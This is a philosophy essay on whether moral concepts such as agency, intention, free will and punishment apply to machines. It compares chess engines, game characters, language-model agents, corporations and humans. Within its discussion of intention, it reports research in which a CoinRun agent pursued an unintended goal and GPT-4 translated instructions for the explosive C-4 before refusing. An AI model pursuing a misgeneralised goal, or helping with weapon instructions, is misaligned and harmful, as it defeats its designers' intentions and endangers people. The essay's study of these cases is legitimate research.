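# Intentionality and agency as the common basis of moral concepts for humans and machines

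## The question and its terms

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and of whom others can make moral demands. An adult who borrows a car and promises to return it on Sunday is a moral agent, but the car is not. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral agent, and the disagreement has become more practical now that machines drive, trade and help to diagnose patients. On one view, morality, justice and punishment apply to anything that represents its situation, has goals and chooses among options, and some game-playing programs already do that. Others hold that humans have something more, such as free will, self-awareness or conscious feeling, and that without it moral terms lose their meaning, or at least their use is no longer justified.

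Suppose a chess program leaves a knight where its opponent can take it. The opponent takes it, and four moves later the program gives checkmate. Onlookers will say, as they would of a person, that the program sacrificed a knight, set a trap and punished greed. Some of this language fits fairly well. Saying that the program "chose" its move is not much of a stretch, since it compared that move with others and picked it because it scored best. Giving the program credit is not much of a stretch either. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, credits Deep Blue itself, not its designers at IBM, with beating the world champion Garry Kasparov, though he adds that nothing it could do on the board would be a misdeed. "Trap" fits less well, because a person who sets one counts on the other player overlooking something, while a typical chess program assumes the strongest reply. "Punished" is just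 how chess players talk, and nobody means that the loser was punished for wrongdoing.

The words "guilty", "cruel" and "unjust" don't apply to a chess program. Its opponent agreed to the game, and it cannot cheat because it picks only from a list of legal moves. Perhaps the words don't apply because chess is too limited a setting for any wrongdoing, and the same sort of program could be guilty of something in a larger world. Or the program may be the wrong kind of thing for these words to describe in any setting.

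### The minimal view

One view, which can be called the minimal view, is that moral concepts need only the kind of intentional agency that a game-playing program has. Intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it, is the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. This is easily confused with the everyday sense of "intentional", which is doing something on purpose. Someone who trips on a kerb does not fall on purpose, but she has a belief about the pavement as she falls.

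Sentences in books are also about things, although books have no minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sets out the natural reply that these sentences get their aboutness from writers and readers. A printed forecast of rain therefore has derived intentionality. The reader's worry about getting wet has intrinsic (also called "original") intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Inside the chess engine, a string of bits stands for the knight. Philosophers dispute whether it could ever do so in its own right, or only because programmers set it up that way. The minimal view does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that the string affect the choice of moves as a belief about the knight would.

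An intentional agent is a system that pursues goals on the basis of representations of its situation, like a dog that scratches at the door to get out. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about, or rankings of such states. Neither definition includes feeling. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by ascribing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them. A chess player adopts this stance towards a chess engine when she thinks, "it wants my queen, so it will move the bishop".

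With these terms the minimal view comes to a short argument:

1. Punishment, justice and morality regulate the conduct of agents.
2. Regulating conduct requires only that the agents represent their situation, prefer some outcomes to others, and choose.
3. Some game programs represent, prefer and choose.
4. So punishment, justice and morality can apply to some game programs.

Hardly anyone in the academic debate goes this far. The closest position is what Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, call the functionalist view, on which moral agency requires only certain patterns of behaviour and reaction. They attribute its clearest version to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who require that a system interact with its environment, be able to change its own state without an immediate external stimulus, and adapt how it does so based on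 results. This is less demanding than the minimal view, since it requires no internal mental states. But Floridi and Sanders's conclusions are more limited. On their account, an artificial agent can be a source of evil, and people may censure or reprogram it, but they do not blame it.

The argument also has a gap. Premise 2 states what regulating conduct requires, so the conclusion follows only if punishment, justice and morality do nothing except regulate conduct, and premise 1 does not claim that. Suppose part of the point of punishing someone is to make her understand what she did to her victim. Then a system that responds to penalties but understands nothing would have everything regulation requires, yet punishing it would not serve that purpose. Premise 3 is also open to challenge. The computer scientist McCarthy (2000) grants a chess program a minimal kind of free will because it considers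 alternatives, but List thinks this reads too much into a machine whose play we can explain without mentioning choice.

### What the rivals add

Some critics of the minimal view also require free will, the capacity to choose among alternatives and control the resulting act. On the ordinary understanding, a diner who picks soup over salad has this capacity, unlike a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase. Morris (2023) says in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* that philosophers from the various camps nearly agree that free will is the control condition for moral responsibility, which concerns whether the act was up to the agent.

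Philosophers disagree about what free will requires. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one. Even if the diner's brain and upbringing settled long ago that she would order the soup, she ordered it because she likes soup, and for many compatibilists that kind of link between preference and act is enough. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. If they are right, deterministic code does not by itself rule out free will in the chess engine, and the remaining dispute with the minimal view is over how rich a choice has to be.

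Self-awareness is a system's ability to represent and assess its own states and acts, whether or not it feels anything. A student shows it when she notices that she keeps dropping minus signs and starts checking for them. Dennett considers a capacity of this sort (beliefs about one's own beliefs, desires about one's own desires) a precondition of moral responsibility, and sees little sign of it in Deep Blue. His view is plausible, because it is hard to hold someone to a standard if she cannot compare her own conduct with it.

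The most demanding critics hold that moral agency requires consciousness in the sense of subjective experience, such as what it feels like to have a toothache. Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments for this requirement. One is that competent moral judgment draws on felt compassion and other moral emotions. The other is that praise and blame lose their meaning when directed at something that can feel neither pride nor remorse. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects the requirement. She thinks moral agency plainly requires access consciousness, which means having information available for memory and reasoning, but she denies that it requires experience. From here on, "consciousness" means experience.

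Each of these additions needs its own test, because a system might have one without another. A program might track its own errors closely and feel nothing, while a newborn presumably feels a great deal but tracks very little. List likewise separates free will from consciousness. On his definitions, a system could in principle choose and control its acts without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything.

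### Applying a word and acting on it

Someone who says it is meaningless to punish a machine might mean that nothing anyone does to a machine could count as punishment, or that it would count but there would be no good reason to do it. Much of the argument between the minimal view and its critics comes from switching between these two claims.

A court that jails an innocent man has still punished him, but without justification. So "punishment requires free will" could be true as a claim about when punishment is right, even if it is false as a claim about what punishment is.

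Caruso (2022), in *Punishment and Desert*, shows how far the two can be separated even among humans. He argues against the retributive justification of punishment, which appeals to desert, the idea that a wrongdoer merits blame or suffering for the act itself, whether or not this does any good. Someone who wants a dying war criminal in prison, knowing that he can harm nobody again and that his sentence will deter nobody, is appealing to desert. Caruso argues that it is unclear whether people have the free will and responsibility that retributive punishment would need, and concludes that it is unjustified. He still accepts that prisons punish people, since that is the practice he objects to. Dennett disagreed with him, partly because, according to Philosophy Now's *On Retributive Punishment*, he considered a compatibilist free will necessary for any coherent view of morality. Dennett therefore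 did not hold the minimal view, although his account of agency supports it more than any other philosopher's does.

The numbered argument is about whether moral concepts apply to machines. Someone could accept every line and still think that punishing a chess engine would be pointless or wrong. A defender who wants practical conclusions needs a further argument about what such treatment would achieve, or what the engine deserves.

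The two questions are closer together for moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an act if she is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting, for example, is a fitting target of blame, and calling her one already says something about how others may treat her. List calls free will a descriptive and explanatory notion and moral responsibility a normative one. The two questions still differ slightly, since a man may fully deserve a reproach that it would be cruel to deliver at his mother's funeral.

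### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to moral demands. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn is a patient but not an agent, while most adults are both. Some ethical theories base moral standing on agency, but Behdadi and Munthe do not assume this, and there are reasons to be cautious about assuming it for machines. A program that suffered but understood nothing would be only a patient. A robot of the kind Semler imagines, which acts for moral reasons but has no experiences, would be an agent and quite possibly not a patient. In that case, it would have obligations to people without being owed any in return.

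"Moral agent" has several meanings. The standard notion, as Brey (2014) describes it, covers beings that can act morally and that others expect to do so. Semler finds writers using the term for having obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, and being competent in moral matters, and she notes that at least some of these can be present without the others. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, deliberately separates them. She describes machines that could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and base decisions on them, much as a chess program picks out what matters on the board. She counts these machines as functional moral agents without any moral responsibility.

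A moral agent is not responsible for everything she brings about. A driver who crashes because she was texting is to blame, but one whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is not, though both are moral agents. When a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is at fault in the way the texting driver is. Suppose a trading program learns from market data a tactic its makers could not have predicted, and ruins a pension fund with it. The makers seem to lack the foresight that blame requires, and the program may not be the sort of thing one can blame. A case in which a machine does harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for blame is called a responsibility gap. A defender of the minimal view could hold the program itself responsible, but that might not give the pensioners anyone to be angry with in a sense that matters to them.

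### Six systems to test

The same six examples go through every test.

- A lookup program that plays noughts and crosses. It stores a reply for each position that can arise, finds the current position in its table and plays what it finds there. It compares nothing while it plays.
- A chess engine that searches. It lists the legal moves, tries each some way ahead, scores the positions that result and plays the move with the best score. The knight sacrifice came from an engine like this.
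- A game character that plans, say a guard in a game about burglary. The guard's controller, the code that directs it, holds a goal (catch the intruder) and a map of which doors are open. It strings actions together into a route and makes a new plan when a door turns out to be locked.
- An AI agent built on a language model. The model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue it, and additional software lets its output run searches, edit files or send messages. Given the job of organising a conference, it can break the work into steps and carry them out, and it can also discuss in fluent English whether the seating plan is fair.
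- A corporation, such as an airline. It settles on goals and acts on them through boards, budgets and votes, and List argues that suitably organised groups meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires. Semler's remark about such groups is worth keeping in mind: they lack consciousness as groups, but their members have it.
- An adult human who is awake, sober and under no threat. Everyday practice applies all the moral words to her. An account on which she fails must therefore give way, or else, like Caruso's, ask people to change part of the practice.

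The lookup program could in principle have a table large enough to hold exactly the moves that the searching engine would play. Anyone who judges the two differently must therefore care about how a move is produced as well as which move it is.

Developers use "game engine" for the software framework, such as Unity or Unreal, that draws scenes and computes collisions for many games. Below, the term means a program that plays a game or directs its characters. If game software has agency, it lies in this program. The framework moves a guard's legs much as it moves a falling crate, and it has no goal of stopping an intruder. List similarly argues that if an AI system has free will, it belongs to the agent that the computer implements, not to the computer as a physical device.

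Each test ends with a verdict on all six, beginning with whether they act on beliefs and goals at all.

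## Does the system act on beliefs and goals?

People can't observe beliefs directly, whether in a person or a chess engine, so they infer one another's beliefs and goals from behaviour. With a machine, they can also read the program. For some of the six systems, the behaviour and the code suggest different answers about whether the system acts on beliefs and goals, so the conclusion depends on which kind of evidence counts.

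### Predicting Deep Blue

In the first game of their 1996 match, while Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue spent a move on capturing a pawn that was out of the action. Dennett takes the game as a case where beliefs and desires explain what a machine does. For the pawn capture, the intentional stance goes like this:

1. Ascribe beliefs. Deep Blue has the position in memory and has searched ahead, so credit it with believing that the pawn is there for the taking and that Kasparov's attack will come too late.
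2. Ascribe a goal. Deep Blue wants to win.
3. Work out what a rational player with those beliefs and that goal would do. An extra pawn helps, and taking it is safe, so Deep Blue will take it.

None of this mentions code or circuits. Someone who knew the program could instead work through its instructions by hand (the design stance), and someone who knew the state of every circuit could in principle calculate the move from physics (the physical stance). Both would arrive at the same capture, but either method would take far longer than the game itself.

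The stance can also give the wrong answer. According to Dennett, the grandmasters watching would never have dared to consider such a calm capture under that much pressure. If they expected a defensive move, they went wrong in step 1 by crediting the machine with a human player's doubts about the attack. The capture looks obvious once the machine is credited with the right belief, but it is easy to invent a belief afterwards that makes any move look sensible, so an ascription is useful only if it also helps predict new moves.

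Dennett counts anything as having beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. List finds this test too dependent on the interpreter and asks whether attributing beliefs and desires best explains the system's behaviour. The two approaches agree about Deep Blue.

### Purpose and belief in criminal law

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a prohibited act. The definition that Dennett quotes lists purpose, belief and negligence as culpable states, but not emotion. A murderer who feels nothing is just as guilty, and Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could fully satisfy the requirement. He adds that states of purpose and belief are well-established features of many computer programs.

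Dennett says Deep Blue's states are "not quite" enough, although he finds it hard to see what they lack within the world of the chessboard. Outside it, he requires the higher-order beliefs and desires described earlier. A simpler shortfall is that all of Deep Blue's states are about a chess game, while a murderer has a purpose or a belief about somebody's death. Dennett imagines a grandmaster who could save a life by deliberately losing, and whom we might blame for playing on. Deep Blue would play on too, but it cannot represent the life at stake. That is no reason to think its states are of the wrong kind, since a program that represented more of the world could have the same kind of states about people.

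The same point applies to what Dennett, going by his newspaper files, calls the first robot homicide. In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan pushed a repairman against a machine, which crushed him. The arm presumably had no representation of the man, so his death was an accident. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether a robot can feel malice.

### A game character with a plan

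The chess engine has only one goal, whereas characters in the shooting game F.E.A.R. have several. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains how the studio, Monolith Productions, set up these characters.

The program describes the world as a set of facts, such as whether a gun is loaded. A goal is a state of the world for the character to bring about. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Suppose a soldier's goal is to eliminate a threat and his gun is empty. Firing would eliminate the threat, but it requires a loaded gun, and reloading has the effect of loading it. So the planner has the soldier reload and then fire. A punch would also eliminate the threat, but only at close range, so the soldier would first have to walk up to the enemy.

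In *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003), a character placed in a level without any goals does nothing, even with the player in full view. With the goals "patrol" and "kill enemy", a soldier patrols the warehouse until he sees the player and then opens fire. An assassin with the same goals sticks to a wall out of sight, then jumps down and attacks with his fists. A rat with the same goals just patrols, because it has no action that could hurt anyone. Orkin says the advantage of a goal-oriented planner is that characters decide "not only what to do, but how to do it".

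It is hard to say whether the rat wants to kill the player. Its data includes that goal, but no one could tell from the rat's behavior. If a designer gave it a single biting action, however, it would start attacking.

Beliefs must also be independent of any one action. Monolith's earlier game No One Lives Forever 2 had separate code for each goal, and only the code for working at a desk registered that a character was sitting down. When the player shot an office worker, the worker finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and fell to the floor. In F.E.A.R., all the goals have access to the same information, so a character who dies at his desk can slump over it. Whether different goals can use the same information is a fair test of whether it is a belief or a mere trigger, since my belief that I am sitting down is available to me whether I want to answer the phone or run out of a burning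 building.

The characters also cope with surprises. If the player slams a door on a pursuing soldier, the soldier can make a new plan and fire through the window or come in another way, according to *Three States and a Plan*, GDC Vault's summary of Orkin's talk. So the soldier has goals, has information he can use to pursue any of them, and changes course when that information changes. His purpose even sounds like a murderer's, but he represents the enemy only as a threat with a position, not as somebody who could lose anything by dying.

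### Agent or device?

So far the evidence for beliefs and goals has been partly a matter of impression. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn it into a calculation. One can describe any system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which mostly does whatever best serves some goal. The question is which kind of description made the observed behaviour more probable. If an observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

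probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the behaviour given each goal the system might have, averaged over those goals. D is the corresponding average over the rules the system might be following.

In an example with invented numbers, the observer of the guard in the burglary game compares one goal, "get to the vault", with one rule, "walk the usual loop". For three moves, the loop and the route to the vault are the same. Then the player locks a door, and the guard turns round and makes two moves towards the back stairs.

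| Description | First three moves | Two moves after the door locks | All five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: get to the vault | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.328 |
| Rule: walk the usual loop | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.005 |

The probability that the guard is an agent is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.005), or about 98.5%, up from exactly 50% before the door locked. The observer would have learned nothing about whether the guard was an agent from watching it on a quiet night, so a test for goals usually has to include an obstacle.

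Someone who prefers the rule can amend it to "walk the loop, but take the back stairs if the door is locked." The amended rule fits all five moves as well as the goal does, but it deserves little initial weight because the observer could have added a great many other clauses instead. If it gets 1% of the weight on rules, the probability that the system is an agent drops only to about 97.5%. Each new obstacle requires another clause, which lengthens the rule but not the goal. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a rule's description halves its initial weight.

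Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles, and also when it turned at every wall, although that behaviour could be described as "wanting to avoid walls". A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, but both descriptions fitted it badly, and the calculation only shows which fitted less badly.

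Two of their informal examples matter for the six systems. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, goes directly from a position to a move and plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is much shorter and predicts a lot.

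This is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude lookup tables. The giant chess table imagined earlier would get exactly the same score as the engine, because the score depends only on behaviour. Even the noughts-and-crosses program scores fairly high, since "it tries not to lose" is shorter than a list of replies to a few thousand positions.

The table and the chess engine differ in how a programmer would make them play to lose. The programmer can reverse the sign of the engine's scores, and it will then use the same representation of the board and the same search to lose. Making the table lose requires replacing its entries throughout. The table has a record of the position, but nothing in it functions as a goal for that record to serve, and only its maker had the goal. AlphaGo's network is a harder case, since a trained network might contain something like an evaluation of positions,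 and one would have to look inside to find out.

### What a system intends

An agent pursuing a goal can cause results it does not intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that covers both people and programs. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

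In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to him. Burning it leaves him 40 ahead, and leaving it alone gets him 0. If the payment were guaranteed whatever he did, he would get 100 by leaving the garage alone and only 40 by burning it. He would no longer light the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If instead Alice's car were certain to be destroyed whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would still get him 0. He would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

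The full definition allows for several reasons at once, none sufficient alone. It also depends on what the agent believes, as a case the paper takes from earlier philosophers shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nervousness, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend this death because he did not know who was in the road.

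A court might be less lenient with Bob, because legal intent can include the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance can be found to have intended the passengers' deaths. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a machine could foresee that its plan will kill someone, carry it out, and not have intended the death. That seems to describe the machine's goals correctly, but it would be a poor excuse for the killing.

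The definition can reveal goals that nobody meant a system to have. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the right-hand end. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so it had not intended to get the coin, although it had seemed to in every training run. A second program, trained with coins in varied places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it.

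The definition also helps distinguish the chess engine from the lookup program. Suppose the rules change so that the first player wins whatever happens, and programmers write this into the engine's search. Every move now scores the same, so a knight sacrifice is no better than any other move. Under the definition, this means the engine had intended to win. The lookup program has no scores to change, so its table gives the same reply as before.

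### Beliefs and goals in language models

Ward and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

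Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. On a naive reading of the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once the knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood all along, and the word "C-4" made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. The refusal is consistent with both a change in beliefs, as in the first explanation, and a change in goals, as in the second. Ward and colleagues also question whether a language model uses a causal model of its surroundings as consistently as their definition assumes.

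These were a few short conversations with a model that is now several generations old. More recent work gives some reasons for doubt, mostly indirect. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points out that a model usually picks each word at random from a range of probable ones, so the same question can get different answers. He cites a 2025 experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that language models show amplified human biases in moral decisions. He also cites studies from 2024 to 2026 which found that models that take in pictures or sound along with text often rely too heavily on the text and describe things that are not there.

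Some kinds of instability count more against beliefs than others. A person who explains the same thing twice will use different words, and nobody concludes that she has no view. Contradictory answers are more serious, because they leave little for "what the model believes" to refer to. Biases are weaker evidence, since humans have both biases and beliefs. The findings about pictures are more worrying, because a system whose account of a scene does not depend much on the scene fails at something that even the guard manages with his doors.

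A language model takes on whatever goal its instructions set, and the soldiers in F.E.A.R. get theirs from a designer. A goal that comes from outside can still be stable. An agent organising a conference has to keep track of the date and budget across many steps, and look for another venue if the first one cancels. If it does this reliably, it is pursuing the goal for as long as the job lasts. It may have no goal that carries over to the next job, but the minimal view does not require one.

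### Is the aboutness only borrowed?

Keshet's main objection would remain even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent. He holds that its states have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who write and read the text. He compares a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature with a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard, and says that the person is mistaken but the thermometer is only faulty.

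The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to match the shapes of the characters and find which shapes to pass back. The answers make sense to the people outside, but he understands none of them. A computer also manipulates symbols by their form, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. If symbols get their meaning only from other symbols, it is unclear how any of them can be about the world. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone would go from one unknown word to the next.

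The difficulty is more serious for some systems than for others. A knight in chess is just a piece that moves as knights do and stands on some square. A chess engine's symbol for the knight tracks both, so it has nothing further to connect with. Dogs, however, exist whether or not anyone writes about them. The distinction between a fault and a mistake also works less well for chess. An engine in perfect order can look very much mistaken when it rates a position as safe and loses five moves later because the danger lay just beyond the depth of its search.

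*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the objection from aboutness to agency. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs up a gun with strings so that it shoots anyone who opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a list of friends and adds anyone it sees Ted talking to normally at the door. The robot adds the regular postman to the list but kills his substitute, who is not on it. The notes conclude that Ted belongs in a secure hospital and the robot, like the strings, on the scrap heap, because a designed machine has only the agency of its designer. If rewards or artificial evolution shaped the machine, its agency comes from whoever gave the rewards or directed the evolution.

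The conclusion about Ted is convincing, but it concerns who should answer for the death, and the robot might still have beliefs and goals. The strings would have shot anyone, whereas the robot shot the substitute because his face matched nobody on its list. It would have spared him if he had once chatted with Ted on the doorstep. Any explanation of this difference has to mention what the robot had stored about people.

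Dennett's reply to the general objection is that human aboutness is derived too. Natural selection designed brains for finding food and avoiding predators, and brain states came to be about food and predators by helping with those tasks. An account on the website of Poplog, an AI programming system, says he insists that human intentionality may just as well be a matter of taking a predictive stance. A defender of the notes can answer that natural selection is not a person, so humans have no designer to borrow agency from. But it would be strange if the absence of a designer made such a difference. In his essay on HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett argues that engineers could in principle write, bit by bit, a mind with a made-up biography, and that it would have exactly the same capacities as a mind that had lived through those events. Their different histories would then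 be the only basis for calling the written mind's thoughts borrowed and the other mind's thoughts its own.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, asks whether a system has internal states about things outside it and whether these states cause what it does, not merely whether it is useful to treat the system as if it had reasons. If a computer represents where Jones is standing and that Jones is to be killed, and these representations lead it to kill him, its own states explain the killing, but they do not if the machine hits Jones because a power surge flipped some switches. Powers cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who thought that chess programs already had such states, since their symbols stand for the pieces and their moves show that they intend to win.

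Powers responds to the Chinese room argument by asking what evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, and says he can think of none. This is weak, because the same could be said of a thermostat. His causal condition is more useful, because it is all that the minimal view requires. It doesn't refute Searle, who could grant that the rule book causes the answers and still deny that anything in the room understands them. Whether the states also mean something to the system becomes important when moral understanding is at issue, and Keshet's case against holding language models responsible depends on the answer.

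### Too much purpose and too little

We can ascribe too much purpose to a system or too little. People who say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm are usually joking, but if we take the remark seriously, we can use it to make predictions. A person who wanted a warm room and noticed an open window would close it, whereas a thermostat just keeps the heating on. We ascribe too much purpose when we expect resourcefulness the system never shows, or when a simple rule would predict everything it does.

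Players of F.E.A.R. can make this mistake about whole squads when enemies close in from two sides and seem to have agreed on a pincer movement. Lancaster University's *F.E.A.R* explains that a separate squad manager assigns goals to characters who are near each other, and that the characters are unaware of their squad-mates. An order to move to cover closer to the player can be enough to produce a pincer. Each soldier does have the goal of reaching his cover, but neither the soldiers nor the manager need have planned the pincer.

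The opposite mistake is to say that a chess engine can't really want anything because we know it is "just" doing arithmetic. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes a thought experiment about beings so good at physics that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead from the movements of particles, without ever thinking of brokers as people with beliefs. The brokers would still have beliefs, so knowing the mechanism behind a system's behavior doesn't rule out its having them.

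The physicists would also miss that very different movements of particles can have the same result. A broker who wants to sell might phone, send an email or walk across the room, and each would lead to the same sale. Likewise, two chess engines may share no code, but an opponent who leaves her queen undefended can expect either of them to take it. Even someone who denies on principle that engines have goals will protect her queen, and she will find it hard to explain why without mentioning what the engine is trying to do.

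### The six systems

To pass this test, a system must have information about its situation that it can use for different goals, and something that works as a goal. Changing either one must change what the system does in the way one would expect.

- The lookup program fails. Its moves look purposeful, and a purely behavioural test would probably let it through, but it contains nothing that works as a goal. Anyone who thinks that behaviour is all that matters will disagree, and will have to say the same about the giant chess table.
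- The chess engine passes, within chess. Its states are about pieces and squares, and it has no goals that concern people.
- The game character passes, since what the guard has stored about the doors changes his route to the intruder. His world is larger than a chessboard but still contains nobody who can really be hurt.
- The AI agent built on a language model passes for the length of a task, if it keeps to its goal and adjusts when circumstances change. Whether it has settled beliefs and goals apart from its instructions is an open question, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.
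- The corporation passes. The airline cuts a route when its accounts show a loss and would keep the route if a subsidy covered it, even if some of its directors never wanted to fly there.
- The adult human passes. Her goals shift and some of her beliefs conflict, so perfect consistency can't be a condition for the others either.

The engine and the guard therefore satisfy two parts of the minimal view's third premise, since they represent their situation and prefer some outcomes to others. Another part of the premise is that they choose.

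## Does the system choose, and could it have done otherwise?

The chess engine and the guard act on beliefs and goals, but the minimal view also requires them to choose. Both run on ordinary deterministic code. The engine plays the same move whenever it is restarted in the same position with the same settings, so it is hard to see how it could have played another. But a human brain may be deterministic too, and an account of choice that applies to people may also apply to engines.

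### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy's 2000 paper opens with these words, which he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. McCarthy thinks they can also be true of a simple deterministic machine, and his definition of "can" shows how. He considers several small machines, or automata, wired together. Each has a state, which is a number, and its next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one automaton can do, he disconnects its outgoing wires and lets an outsider send any signals along them, leaving everything else alone. The automaton can bring about a result if some series of these signals would eventually bring it about. Whether it will do so depends on the signals its own rule makes it send.

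His numerical example has three automata, which all start in state 0:

- Automaton 1 goes up by 1 at each step. It sends the signal 2 while it is in state 0, and the signal 1 afterwards.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 if it starts there, and sends the signal 0 as long as it does.

The question is whether automaton 2 will ever be in state 1.

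| Who controls the signals at the start | Automaton 2 after one step |
|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0 + 2 + (2 × 0) = 2 |
| An outsider replaces automaton 1's signal with 1 | 0 + 1 + (2 × 0) = 1 |
| An outsider replaces automaton 3's signal with the lowest possible, 0 | 0 + 2 + (2 × 0) = 2 |

Left alone, automaton 2 goes from 0 to 2, then 3, 4 and so on. It never goes down, so it will never be in state 1. Automaton 1 can put it in state 1 by sending 1 as its first signal, but it won't, because its rule makes it send 2. Automaton 3 can't put it there, because automaton 2 receives the 2 from automaton 1 whatever automaton 3 sends, and no signal is negative. Although everything in the example follows from the starting states, what automaton 1 can do still differs from what it will do.

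McCarthy thinks this is roughly the right notion of "can" for a robot that decides by reasoning. Until the robot finishes reasoning, it has not worked out what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat everything its outputs could achieve as something it can do.

What a person can do depends on what the outsider controls. If the outsider controls a man's joints, the man "can" jump over a building, since some movement of the joints would get him over it. If the outsider controls only the nerve signals to the muscles, the man can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned. If the outsider controls only his decisions, the man can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy considers all these senses useful. Someone could keep narrowing them until a person can do only what he actually does, but then "can" would mean the same as "does" and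 be redundant. In that narrowest sense, the engine could not have played another move, and the diner could not have ordered the salad.

A system can have options without choosing among them. Automaton 1 is little more than a counter, and nobody would say that it decided to send a 2. The lookup program's output could also have been a different square, but nothing in the program considers the alternatives.

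### Comparing consequences

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds what the counter lacks. A system with this kind of free will works out which actions are available and where each would lead, then does the one whose result it prefers. He writes this as two formulas:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

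Here s is the present situation, a1 and a2 are two possible actions, and Result(a1, s) is the situation that would follow if the actor did a1. In the upper formula, the actor does whatever Choose picks. In the lower one, Choose picks a1 if the actor prefers the result of a1, and a2 otherwise. Result on its own leaves the future open, since it gives an outcome for each action without specifying which action will occur. The actor uses this open model of the future to choose one action deterministically.

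In McCarthy's "greedy John" example, action A1 would leave John with $2 million and A2 with $1 million, and John prefers more wealth to less. It follows that he does A1. Anyone who knows these facts can predict this with certainty, but John still considered A2 and would have done it if the sums had been reversed. He may also be wrong about where A1 leads. The term Result stands for the agent's own rough estimate of an action's outcome, so John still makes a choice even if a bad forecast leads him to choose badly.

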